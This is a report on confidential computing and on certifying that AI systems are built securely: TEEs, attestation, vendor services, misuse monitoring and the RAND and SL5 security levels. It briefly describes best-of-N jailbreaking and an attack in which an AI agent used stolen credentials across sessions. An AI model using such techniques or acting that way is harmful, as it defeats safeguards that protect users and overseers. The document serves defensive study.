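# Confidential computing standards for certifying that AI systems are built securely

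## What confidential computing does and what a security certificate would have to show

Confidential computing protects data and software while a computer is working on them. The processor keeps a region of memory closed to everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and to the staff who administer the machine. The hardware can also send an outsider a signed report identifying the program running there. The usual definition is protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". It comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers.

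Other organizations describe confidential computing differently. *Confidential Computing and Privacy* (Adams, Gray et al., 2024) collects six descriptions from companies and public agencies. Three mention only the central processor, which, read strictly, excludes the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The Consortium's definition covers GPUs. ISO/IEC's international standard for the basic concepts, *Cybersecurity — Confidential computing*, is still a draft.

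Customers who want this protection for an AI system mostly have to rely on the seller's account of it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists the lack of security certifications among the technology's weaknesses. To issue one, an independent body would first have to decide what it was certifying, which depends on who is hiding what from whom.

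### Three parties who do not trust one another

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model that reads patient records and suggests diagnoses, and a hospital wants to use it. Neither owns hardware that can run the model, so the developer rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud company. The hospital's computers send records to that server and receive answers from it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, names the roles. The developer is the model owner. Its secrets are the model's weights (the numbers set by training, up to a few trillion of them in the largest models) and its architecture (the order and layout of the calculations that use those numbers). Anyone who copies both has the model. The hospital is the data owner, and it wants to keep the records it sends and the answers it receives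 private. The cloud company is the service provider. It has no secrets of its own in the computation, but it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read theirs.

The developer wants the weights hidden from the hospital as well as the cloud company. The hospital wants its records hidden from both the cloud company and the developer, even though the developer's model will process them.

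Real projects are set up in much the same way. The University of California, San Francisco hosts a platform where outside developers train models on clinical data. Adams and colleagues report that it keeps the data, the models and the processing in separate protected environments. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a rented cloud machine.

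Companies usually handle this kind of distrust with a contract in which the cloud company promises not to look at the hospital's data. The contract lets the hospital sue after a leak, but preventing an administrator from reading the machine's memory requires technical controls.

### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Data can be at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) or in use (being processed). Encrypting data in the first two states is routine. The hospital can encrypt its disks and connect to the server using the same kind of encryption that protects online banking.

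Ordinary encryption stops protecting data when a program starts computing on it. An ordinary program cannot do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so it decrypts them into the server's working memory, where they stay readable until it finishes. Cloud companies generally run many customers' virtual machines (software imitations of a complete computer) on one physical server, under a controlling program called a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all of the virtual machines' memory, and ANSSI describes the cloud company's access as unrestricted.

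With an AI model, the gap exposes two parties. Running a trained model on new input, called inference, consists largely of multiplying the input by the model's weights, so the hospital's records and the developer's weights sit unencrypted in the same memory at the same time. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. The alternative is to decrypt the data only where the cloud company cannot read it.

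### The parts of a protected machine

That place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or machine that hardware isolates from the operating system, the operator and other users. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or altering the data in use inside it, and from altering the code. Outsiders include the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators and the owner of the building. In practice, according to ANSSI, the processor encrypts what the TEE keeps in main memory under a key that no software can obtain, decrypts each piece as the program needs it, and encrypts the result before returning it to memory. A whole virtual machine run this way is called a confidential virtual machine. The hospital needs the isolation to extend to the GPUs too, since the weights and the records are both sent there.

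The isolation has to come from hardware because anyone who controls one layer of software can interfere with the layers above it. For example, a protective program inside the operating system can't defend against someone who controls the operating system.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, this includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system, neither of which the hospital can inspect. Confidential computing aims to shrink the base to the chip with its built-in software, which the manufacturer supplies, and the program running inside the TEE. In the NIST draft, Bartock and colleagues call an element trusted if something else relies on it for a critical requirement, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A component can therefore be in the trusted computing base and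 still be full of bugs. A smaller base is better mainly because it gives an examiner less to check.

The root of trust is the key or component on which all later checks depend. It usually belongs to the chip maker, which signs the keys it builds into each processor. Anyone who stole a copy of those keys could forge reports that pass every later check.

The hospital can use measurements and attestations to check remotely what has been loaded into the TEE. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the TEE's software and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports the TEE's measurements to a remote party, such as the hospital. The hospital then compares them with reference values, which are the measurements that an approved build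 should give.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes both halves of the hospital case as uses for attestation. The document comes from the body that develops internet protocols. In one use, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to it, only to a device that has passed the check. In the other, the holder of confidential data, such as health records, releases the data only to a device that has passed. Who runs the check matters a good deal. IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026), an analysis for Sweden's privacy authority, examines a Swedish project in which a mobile network operator is to supply the protected environment, but Volvo Group intends to control the attestation function itself.

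### One request, from the hospital to the model and back

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch a design that starts with a general-purpose loader, a program that takes in encrypted weights and encrypted input, runs the model and returns encrypted output. The loader itself contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud company and the hospital can all read its source code.

Before the first patient record arrives, the cloud company starts the loader in a TEE on the rented server and copies in the encrypted weights, which the company cannot read. The loader then requests the developer's decryption key through a process called attested key release. It sends an attestation to the key service that holds the key, and the service checks the signature and measurements. If they meet its policy, the service returns the key in a form that only this TEE can open. The loader then decrypts the weights inside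 the TEE.

When a doctor submits a record, the hospital's computer requests its own attestation from the server, traces the signature back to the chip maker and compares the measurements with the reference values for the loader. If any check fails, it sends nothing. Otherwise, it uses an encryption key that came with the attestation to encrypt the record so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The record is unreadable as it crosses the cloud company's network and passes through the host's ordinary software. Inside the TEE, the loader decrypts the record, runs the model on it, encrypts the suggested diagnosis and sends it back by the same route.

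If everything works, the cloud company handles only encrypted data, the developer does not see the record, and the hospital receives an answer but not the model.

### Attestation, audit and certification

Attestation, auditing and certification are separate things, and "attestation" itself has confusingly different meanings. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certifying products, defines it as issuing a statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements, so every certificate counts as an attestation. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, covers protected hardware but uses another definition of attestation: technical assurances about a system's properties, such as a model's performance and fairness.

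An attestation in the computing sense is much narrower. The hospital learns which code a particular machine has loaded, but not whether that code is any good. A carefully written loader and one that secretly copies every record to a log file can both produce valid attestations. Only their measurements differ, and a measurement is useful to the hospital only if a competent person has examined the build it came from.

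That examination is an audit. The ISO/IEC vocabulary describes an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. For the rented server, this could mean reading the loader's source code, checking that the code produces the program in use, and reviewing the list of people who can change the key service's policy. An audit produces findings, which may be bad, and even good findings are not yet a certificate.

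Certification is an independent body's finding that a system meets a published standard. Independence has a fairly strict meaning here: the certifier must be independent of whoever provides the system and must have no interest in it as a user. The hospital's own security team therefore cannot certify the server, however skilled it is. A consultant who works for the developer and under its control cannot do so either, since the vocabulary counts such work as the developer's own. A developer that vouches for its own system has made a declaration. (The digital certificates that link an attestation to the chip maker are something else again. They vouch for keys.)

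A certificate also has to remain accurate after it is issued. Certifiers repeat their checks at intervals, which they call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the system no longer meets the requirements. An ordinary certificate holder might still go months between checks without meeting them. Attestation could help catch this sooner. If the certifier published the measurements of the build it had examined, the hospital's computer could check at every connection that the server was still running that build.

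What a certificate covers matters as much as who issues it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), NIST's introduction to the subject, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does little to show that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a certificate for the server's processor could be completely accurate and still omit the GPUs, the loader and the key service.

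### What "built securely" has to mean

The claim that a system is "built securely" is too broad to test, so it has to be split into narrower claims, each with evidence that could show it to be false. The hospital case needs at least four.

**Who can read the weights?** Attestation and attested key release partly answer this by showing that the key went to a TEE running approved code, but they don't cover other copies of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to when the model is running and point out that an insecure backup could defeat it. They also warn that anyone with permission to edit the key service's policy can, in effect, decrypt the model. An examiner would have to find every copy of the weights and everyone who can change the rules for releasing the key.

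**Who can read the prompts?** A prompt is whatever the user sends to the model, in this case the patient's record. The same paper describes two arrangements that look alike to the hospital. In one, the hospital's computer encrypts the record so that only the TEE can open it. In the other, the encryption ends at the cloud company's own software, which reads the record and passes it on to the TEE. Both protect the model equally well, and a seller could truthfully say of either that the model runs under confidential computing, but in the second the cloud company sees every record. Adams and colleagues also stress that the TEE does not make the records anonymous. It therefore matters what the loader keeps and what it lets out.

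**Which software is running?** Attestation is better suited to this claim than to any other, but it can be incomplete. According to ANSSI, cloud companies often put their own start-up software into a customer's confidential virtual machine, and the attestation may not measure every layer. An examiner would want a list of everything inside the trusted computing base, showing which items the hardware measures and which the hospital has to trust without a measurement.

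The hardware helps least in showing where the model came from. The measurement identifies the loader, and the same loader can run many different models. A developer could have the loader hash the weights file too and include the result in the attestation. The hospital would then know that it was using the same file as last week, but not what data the developer had trained the model on or whether someone had tampered with the weights before the developer encrypted them. Tools for tracing a model back to its training are at an early stage. RAND lists one, AICert, but warns that in August 2025 it was still under development and should not be used in production.

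A server could satisfy all four claims and still run a model that gives bad medical advice. The Confidential Computing Consortium writes that a TEE gives assurance that the computations are the correct ones, so that a user can trust the results. "Correct" here means that the machine ran the program it was given without interference. A model that tends to miss a rare cancer will still tend to miss it on a protected server. The model's behavior needs separate tests, and a certificate of secure construction should state plainly that it does not cover that behavior.

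## Why one company's own safeguards are not enough

Several large AI companies already run or are testing services designed to hide customers' data from their own staff. If one of these companies could prove its claims directly to the hospital, an independent certificate would add little. So far none can prove all its claims, and some of the reasons would apply to any company, however honest or well funded.

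### What the companies have built

*OpenPcc* (2026) compares six designs for running language models on private data, including those from Apple, Google and Anthropic, and grades each on seven properties using only public evidence. The properties include whether a user can get an attestation before sending anything, whether outsiders can rebuild the software from its source code, and whether the company running the service also vouches for the hardware. Its authors have an interest in the result, since they built a rival system and gave it full marks on all seven.

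Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the furthest along and already serves consumers, running the cloud side of Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. The servers use Apple's own chips. Apple publishes their software images in a transparency log, a public, append-only record that makes secret software changes detectable. Researchers can download and examine the images. However, Apple has released only part of the source code and build process, so outsiders cannot rebuild an image to confirm where it came from. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple's servers. An attacker would have to break into both the relay and a server to learn who asked what.

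Google introduced Private AI Compute in 2025. It combines confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and has its own form of attestation. According to *OpenPcc*, Google publishes neither the attested programs nor their source code, so outsiders can't find out what the software does.

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design, not a service. Anthropic has published no code or programs to go with it, so the hospital could check only the paper's reasoning.

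OpenAI's effort has two parts. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed in August, looks for misuse across a customer's requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that the rollout began in September. Private Inference, the newer part, uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models are processing them. In late November 2026 it was in a closed trial with a few companies, and the project's leader said that OpenAI was still acquiring confidential computing capacity. Outsiders have very little to check because, as IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* noted, OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost.

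### Where a single company falls short

If a company both runs a service and vouches for it, the customer still has to trust that company. Apple, for example, designs the chips, operates the authority that certifies their keys and runs the service. *OpenPcc* points out that outsiders would have no independent protection if an insider misused those keys, and concludes that the root of trust should belong to someone other than the service provider.

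A developer can meet this objection by using other companies' processors. On the rented server in the hospital case, Intel or AMD would vouch for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPUs.

The loader is harder to deal with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if one party controls the build, the others can no longer rely on the assurance. A developer could publish clean source code and then compile a version that also copies patient records. The main remedy they suggest is a build process that produces an identical file every time, so that the hospital, or someone it trusts, can repeat the build and compare the results. This solves the problem of a developer vouching for itself only if a second party actually does the check.

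Using other companies' processors also makes the developer dependent on suppliers it cannot fully inspect. A chip maker could introduce a flaw by accident, or an attacker could plant one by altering the maker's source code or tampering with hardware on its way to the data center. The cloud company could also bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights if the developer kept its decryption key in the cloud company's key service, which is the most convenient place for it. The developer could instead run a key service on its own machines, though it has no in-house alternative for the chips. Building that service securely and making it check attestations correctly could be challenging engineering, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

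So the developer cannot vouch for the whole system by itself. Someone has to examine the suppliers, and it would be wasteful for every developer to do that separately. Amazon's cloud provides a precedent for sharing the work. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which isolates virtual machines on its servers, to give its staff no access to customers' data. Outsiders find such a claim hard to verify, so the security firm NCC Group examined it and published a report in 2023 that any customer can read. The report did not require an industry standard, but a standard would help customers compare it with a report on a different cloud.

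Large developers also spread their models over many kinds of hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, says that Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and has partnerships with all three major cloud companies. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Oracle among its suppliers. OpenAI has also worked with Broadcom to design its own chip, Jalapeño, for running models.

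These chips have not all offered the same protection. In public documentation from around the start of 2026, the blogger elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's GPUs had confidential computing built in. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no equivalent, and AMD's GPUs relied on the main processor's protected environment. Some of this may have changed since. elsiejang1 concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that holds them.

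A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a certificate for them would have to cover every place where the developer keeps them. The developer can keep its most valuable models on the best-protected chips, though this gets harder to enforce as the range of hardware grows. A certificate for a hospital's patient records could be much narrower, because the records go to one server and the hospital needs to know only about that server.

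*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. The paper draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. For importance, a national policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, using confidential computing to protect key parts of AI systems ranked fourth, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh. Confidential computing was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where an open library of security tools and guidance ranked first.

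Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if the field adopted the recommendations, which include more standards. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with that conflict of interest in mind.

Even if the claim about states is right, it mostly supports measures other than certification. Gekker and colleagues propose remedies that include classified intelligence from governments, public money for defenses that companies can't justify commercially, and staff vetting, none of which a certifier can supply. A certifier could, however, stop a company from advertising protection against governments when it has tested its system only against ordinary criminals.

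Customers have no good way to compare one company's evidence with another's. Apple offers logged software images, Google offers attestations of software it does not publish, and Anthropic offers a design paper. *OpenPcc* examines this material closely, but its grades do not match its own text. Its table gives Google full marks for separating the service from the root of trust, while the text says that Google controls both. The table gives Anthropic no credit for attestation, although the text lists Anthropic's design among those that provide it. These may be simple mistakes, but a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to do better. Comparison would be easier if every company had to answer the same questions with the same kinds of evidence.

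### The case for doing without a standard

Openness might give customers better assurance than a certificate. A certifier examines a system from time to time and publishes a verdict, which customers have to accept. A company that publishes its source code, makes its builds reproducible and logs every release lets anyone check the system at any time, including rivals and critics who have reason to look for faults.

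This is feasible on hardware that anyone can buy. *OpenPcc* presents an open-source prototype built with Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. In a test with a small language model, the software's overhead per request was less than a tenth of the GPU's computing time, not counting the slowdown from the protected hardware. Independent researchers, with no standard to guide them, also find weaknesses in the big companies' services. The paper cites an attack by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that steals access tokens from Apple Intelligence.

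This argument largely succeeds for the claim about which software is running. An expert with the source code, a repeatable build and a log can check that claim, so a certificate would mainly save the hospital the cost of hiring one. That is still useful, because few hospitals employ people who can audit a loader, and no outside researcher has a duty to examine each release, so a bad release could go unnoticed even though it is in the log.

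The argument fails for facts that aren't in the code, such as who can change the key service's policy, where the backups are, or which employees can enter the server room. Someone has to check these on site. The developer could reasonably refuse to open its premises and key records to the public but agree to show them to one examiner bound to secrecy.

Another objection is that it is too early to write a standard. According to the blogger elsiejang1, NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023. NVIDIA shipped the first GPUs with the feature that July. Certifiers following the NIST guidance could have approved a server that protected its main processor but left the model weights readable in its GPUs. The blogger wrote that the guidance still did not cover AI chips nearly three years later.

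Early standards can also favor the companies that are already ahead. If a standard written at the start of 2026 had required protection built into the AI chip itself, only NVIDIA could have met it, according to elsiejang1's survey. A looser standard would have allowed chips that rely on the main processor for protection, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is not completely secure. Established companies could also steer a standard toward the designs they already sell.

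This objection is strong against a standard that prescribes particular technology, but weaker against one that prescribes a result and lets each company show how it achieves it. Such a standard could require, for example, that nobody outside the TEE can read the weights in the memory of any chip. The server with the unprotected GPUs would have failed that test in 2023. However, examiners would have to judge each new design on its merits, which takes more skill than working through a checklist and makes their verdicts less consistent. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies are already selling "private" AI services under their own definitions of the word.

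### Hiding prompts while watching for misuse

If the rented server works perfectly, the developer cannot read any records, but it also cannot see when someone steals a hospital employee's login and misuses the model. This may be tolerable for a model that only suggests diagnoses, but it is a more serious problem for general-purpose models that can help someone break into computer networks.

AI companies run automated checks on prompts and answers to detect misuse, but checking each request separately misses some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Stolen logins are also hard to spot because each request looks ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without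 retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. To detect such patterns, a program has to store and compare requests. But many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them.

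From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including for most customers with zero-retention contracts. Its staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. According to the Bloomberg reporter Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. Many companies in regulated industries could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days.

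OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to avoid this. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. Its staff do not see the content even then, though customers can choose to share it when they appeal. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts.

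In August, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence of misuse. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, according to Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and opened a public beta on November 23. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Automated software scans them and sends the customer an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it. The retention period is still 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data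 retention* applies it to every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception.

The new arrangement creates more work for the customer, whose own security staff now have to investigate the alerts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) notes that the arrangement does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. When Anthropic announced the system, it did not say how long a stretch of traffic the software examines at once, so a customer can't tell whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly.

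Both companies' systems mainly control what happens to data after the model has answered. Hiding the prompt while the model is working requires something like Private Inference. Encrypting the stored copy under the customer's key does not fully hide the prompts, because the scanning software needs the decrypted text to compare them. Neither company's announcement explains how a customer could verify that the scanner sends out only the permitted alerts. Gogia thought the approach was entirely feasible and that verification was the difficult part. Customers using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may also have to trust another company, because the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services.

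Confidential computing may solve this problem. The developer could run the scanner inside a TEE, restrict its output to a short alert, and let the hospital check the scanner's attestation in the same way as the loader's. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, similarly argues that attestation and encryption can support safety checks without giving people routine access to the content. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, and says his team wants to work with others to set standards.

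An outsider may have to check updates to the software. The developer will want to change its detection rules often and keep them secret, since an attacker who could read them would know what to avoid. But the hospital will want to know exactly what code is reading its patients' records. An independent examiner could inspect each version in confidence, confirm that it can send out only the permitted alerts, and publish that version's measurement for the hospital's computer to check.

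## Stating the security claim, the attacker and the level of assurance

Suppose the cloud company promises the hospital that "your data is private". An examiner couldn't certify that promise, because the company might mean that it encrypts its disks, that its contracts forbid staff to look at records, or that nobody outside the hospital can ever read them. Whatever the examiner found, the company could say it had meant something weaker.

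A testable version of the claim would read: "While the server is processing a patient's record, no employee of the cloud company can read the record or the answer, even with full control of the host's software. This applies to the hardware and software versions listed below until June 30, 2027, or until any of those versions changes, whichever comes first." An examiner can use an administrator's login to try to read a planted record, then report what happened.

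### The parts of a claim

The testable version names an asset, a property, an attacker, a set of conditions and a period of validity.

A company that advertises "level 4 security" has to name the asset, meaning what it is protecting, because it can protect one asset well and another badly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 protection for its model weights and only level 2 for the techniques and know-how that improve its models. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

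The property is usually confidentiality (nobody else can read the asset), integrity (nobody can alter it) or availability (it is there when needed). Confidential computing does little for availability. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud staff typically have administrative tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, even when they can't log in to the machine running it. The hospital could therefore stop receiving diagnoses even if its data stayed confidential.

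A security claim has to state both the attacker's resources and starting position. A cloud administrator with modest skills already controls the host's software, while a foreign intelligence agency may have hundreds of experts but start outside the building.

The conditions are the facts that must hold for the claim to apply. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* treats the hardware profile as part of the claim and requires a record of it for each deployment. For the hospital, the record would include the processor, the number and model of the GPUs, the firmware versions and the settings that turn on protected mode. Some conditions are assumptions that the examiner can't check, such as that nobody has stolen the chip maker's signing keys. Sellers can abuse conditions. For example, adding "provided the processor has no exploitable flaws" to a claim excludes most of the attackers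 that the hospital is worried about.

The period of validity needs an end date and a list of events that end the claim early. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For the rented server, the list might include a new build of the loader, a firmware update, a published attack on the processor and a change in who controls the key service.

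Attestation can reveal some of these changes, but only if it is recent. An attacker could record a good attestation and send it again after changing the software. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American nonprofit research organization MITRE, has sections on preventing such replays, what happens after a reboot and how often a machine should attest.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

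Certifiers can use an existing description of the attacker instead of writing one for each claim. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
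| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions on standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions on top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states prioritize most |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" the attacker for their level. An SL5 system need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of its attacker's operations.

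To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed the defense against a method at the lowest level where an attacker could realistically use that method. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

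The scale is useful for naming an attacker but less suitable as a test for certifiers to apply. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A certifier could confirm that a developer had installed every SL4 measure and still not know whether an intelligence agency would get in.

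The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so the hospital's records fall outside it. It combines money, skill and existing access into one number, and SL3 groups insiders with criminal gangs even though the defenses against them only partly overlap. SL2 leaves out insiders, so a hospital worried about the cloud company's own staff would learn nothing useful from an SL2 rating.

RAND has since made one level much more specific. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible methods of attack, and says that developers could introduce them within six to 12 months. An examiner could check the controls one by one. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, the US standards institute's general catalog of security controls.

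### What SL4 and SL5 require of confidential computing

In RAND's 2024 report, confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available". RAND judged that it was not ready for production in mid-2024, though its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights.

Among the attackers RAND describes, a dishonest cloud administrator is closest to the insiders at SL3. RAND lists confidential computing at SL4, not SL3. Its SL3 measures give few people access to the weights and make them use software that hinders copying. This can work for a developer that runs its own machines. But a developer that rents servers doesn't choose the cloud company's administrators and can't supervise them, so it may need confidential computing even to stop an SL3 attacker.

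According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires a TEE at SL4 and SL5 to protect against physical attacks, and to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights inside the TEE. The code must also be specified, audited and signed beforehand, and the audit must establish that the code uses the weights only as the AI workload needs and does not leak them.

Read strictly, the key requirement rules out the current hospital arrangement, because the decryption key is held in the developer's key service, outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner can't read them directly. The developer of a diagnostic model might reasonably consider this excessive, but then it shouldn't advertise SL4.

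SL5 also requires a developer to store its weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

### The draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning the top level into written requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that aims to make it possible for AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

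The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on the current path will probably reach that point before SL5. The protected network has no outside connections, so a server that answers a hospital's requests over the internet could not comply. The draft is still useful for the hospital case because it lists in detail what a secure AI chip should do.

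The SL5 overlay is based on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls with blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills in those blanks for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, control IA-3 requires an organization to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, but leaves the devices unspecified. The SL5 overlay specifies AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in the areas that hold the model weights, and adds that they must support remote attestation.

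These are the main controls for accelerators:

| Control | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| IA-3 | Accelerators prove their identity and configuration, and authenticate one another before exchanging data |
| SC-28(3) | Each accelerator keeps its keys in a secure component that the host can't access |
| SC-49 | The accelerator itself, not the host, blocks the host from reading sensitive memory |
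| SC-8(1) | Accelerators encrypt everything they send over the links between them |
| SI-7(9), SI-7(10) | The accelerator verifies its own start-up and accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer |
| SI-7(15) | The accelerator checks the signature on all code before running it |
| SR-9, SR-9(1) | Tamper protection covers every place where data is unencrypted, and chip makers use it from design onward |
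| SR-5(2) | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them |

SR-5(2) comes closest to a certifier's work. The buyer has to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A product can fail each of these tests, and an independent laboratory could run all of them.

Thiergart and colleagues identify several weaknesses in commercial chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may also defeat the GPU's. Chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The chips also lack a defense against composition attacks, in which someone who controls the host arranges individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Checking each operation's signature doesn't prevent this,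 because every signature is genuine.

The draft describes two possible remedies for composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip's firmware verify the order of operations and also removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. A developer could instead combine many operations into larger units and check that these can't leak data, either alone or together. That would not require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the developer's software. Better isolation has to come from the chip makers, and buyers need to ask for it years ahead, before a design goes to the factory.

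The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a preliminary draft. The online edition was updated on June 4 but is still version 0.1, and its *Security Architecture Overview* describes the same gaps in commercial chips as the March text.

The draft has 43 controls and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so a developer that met all 43 would not have reached SL5. The complete version is meant to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which has many more requirements.

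The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Making the controls stricter can't resolve this, because the question is how much to trust the person who checked them.

### How much confidence an audit gives

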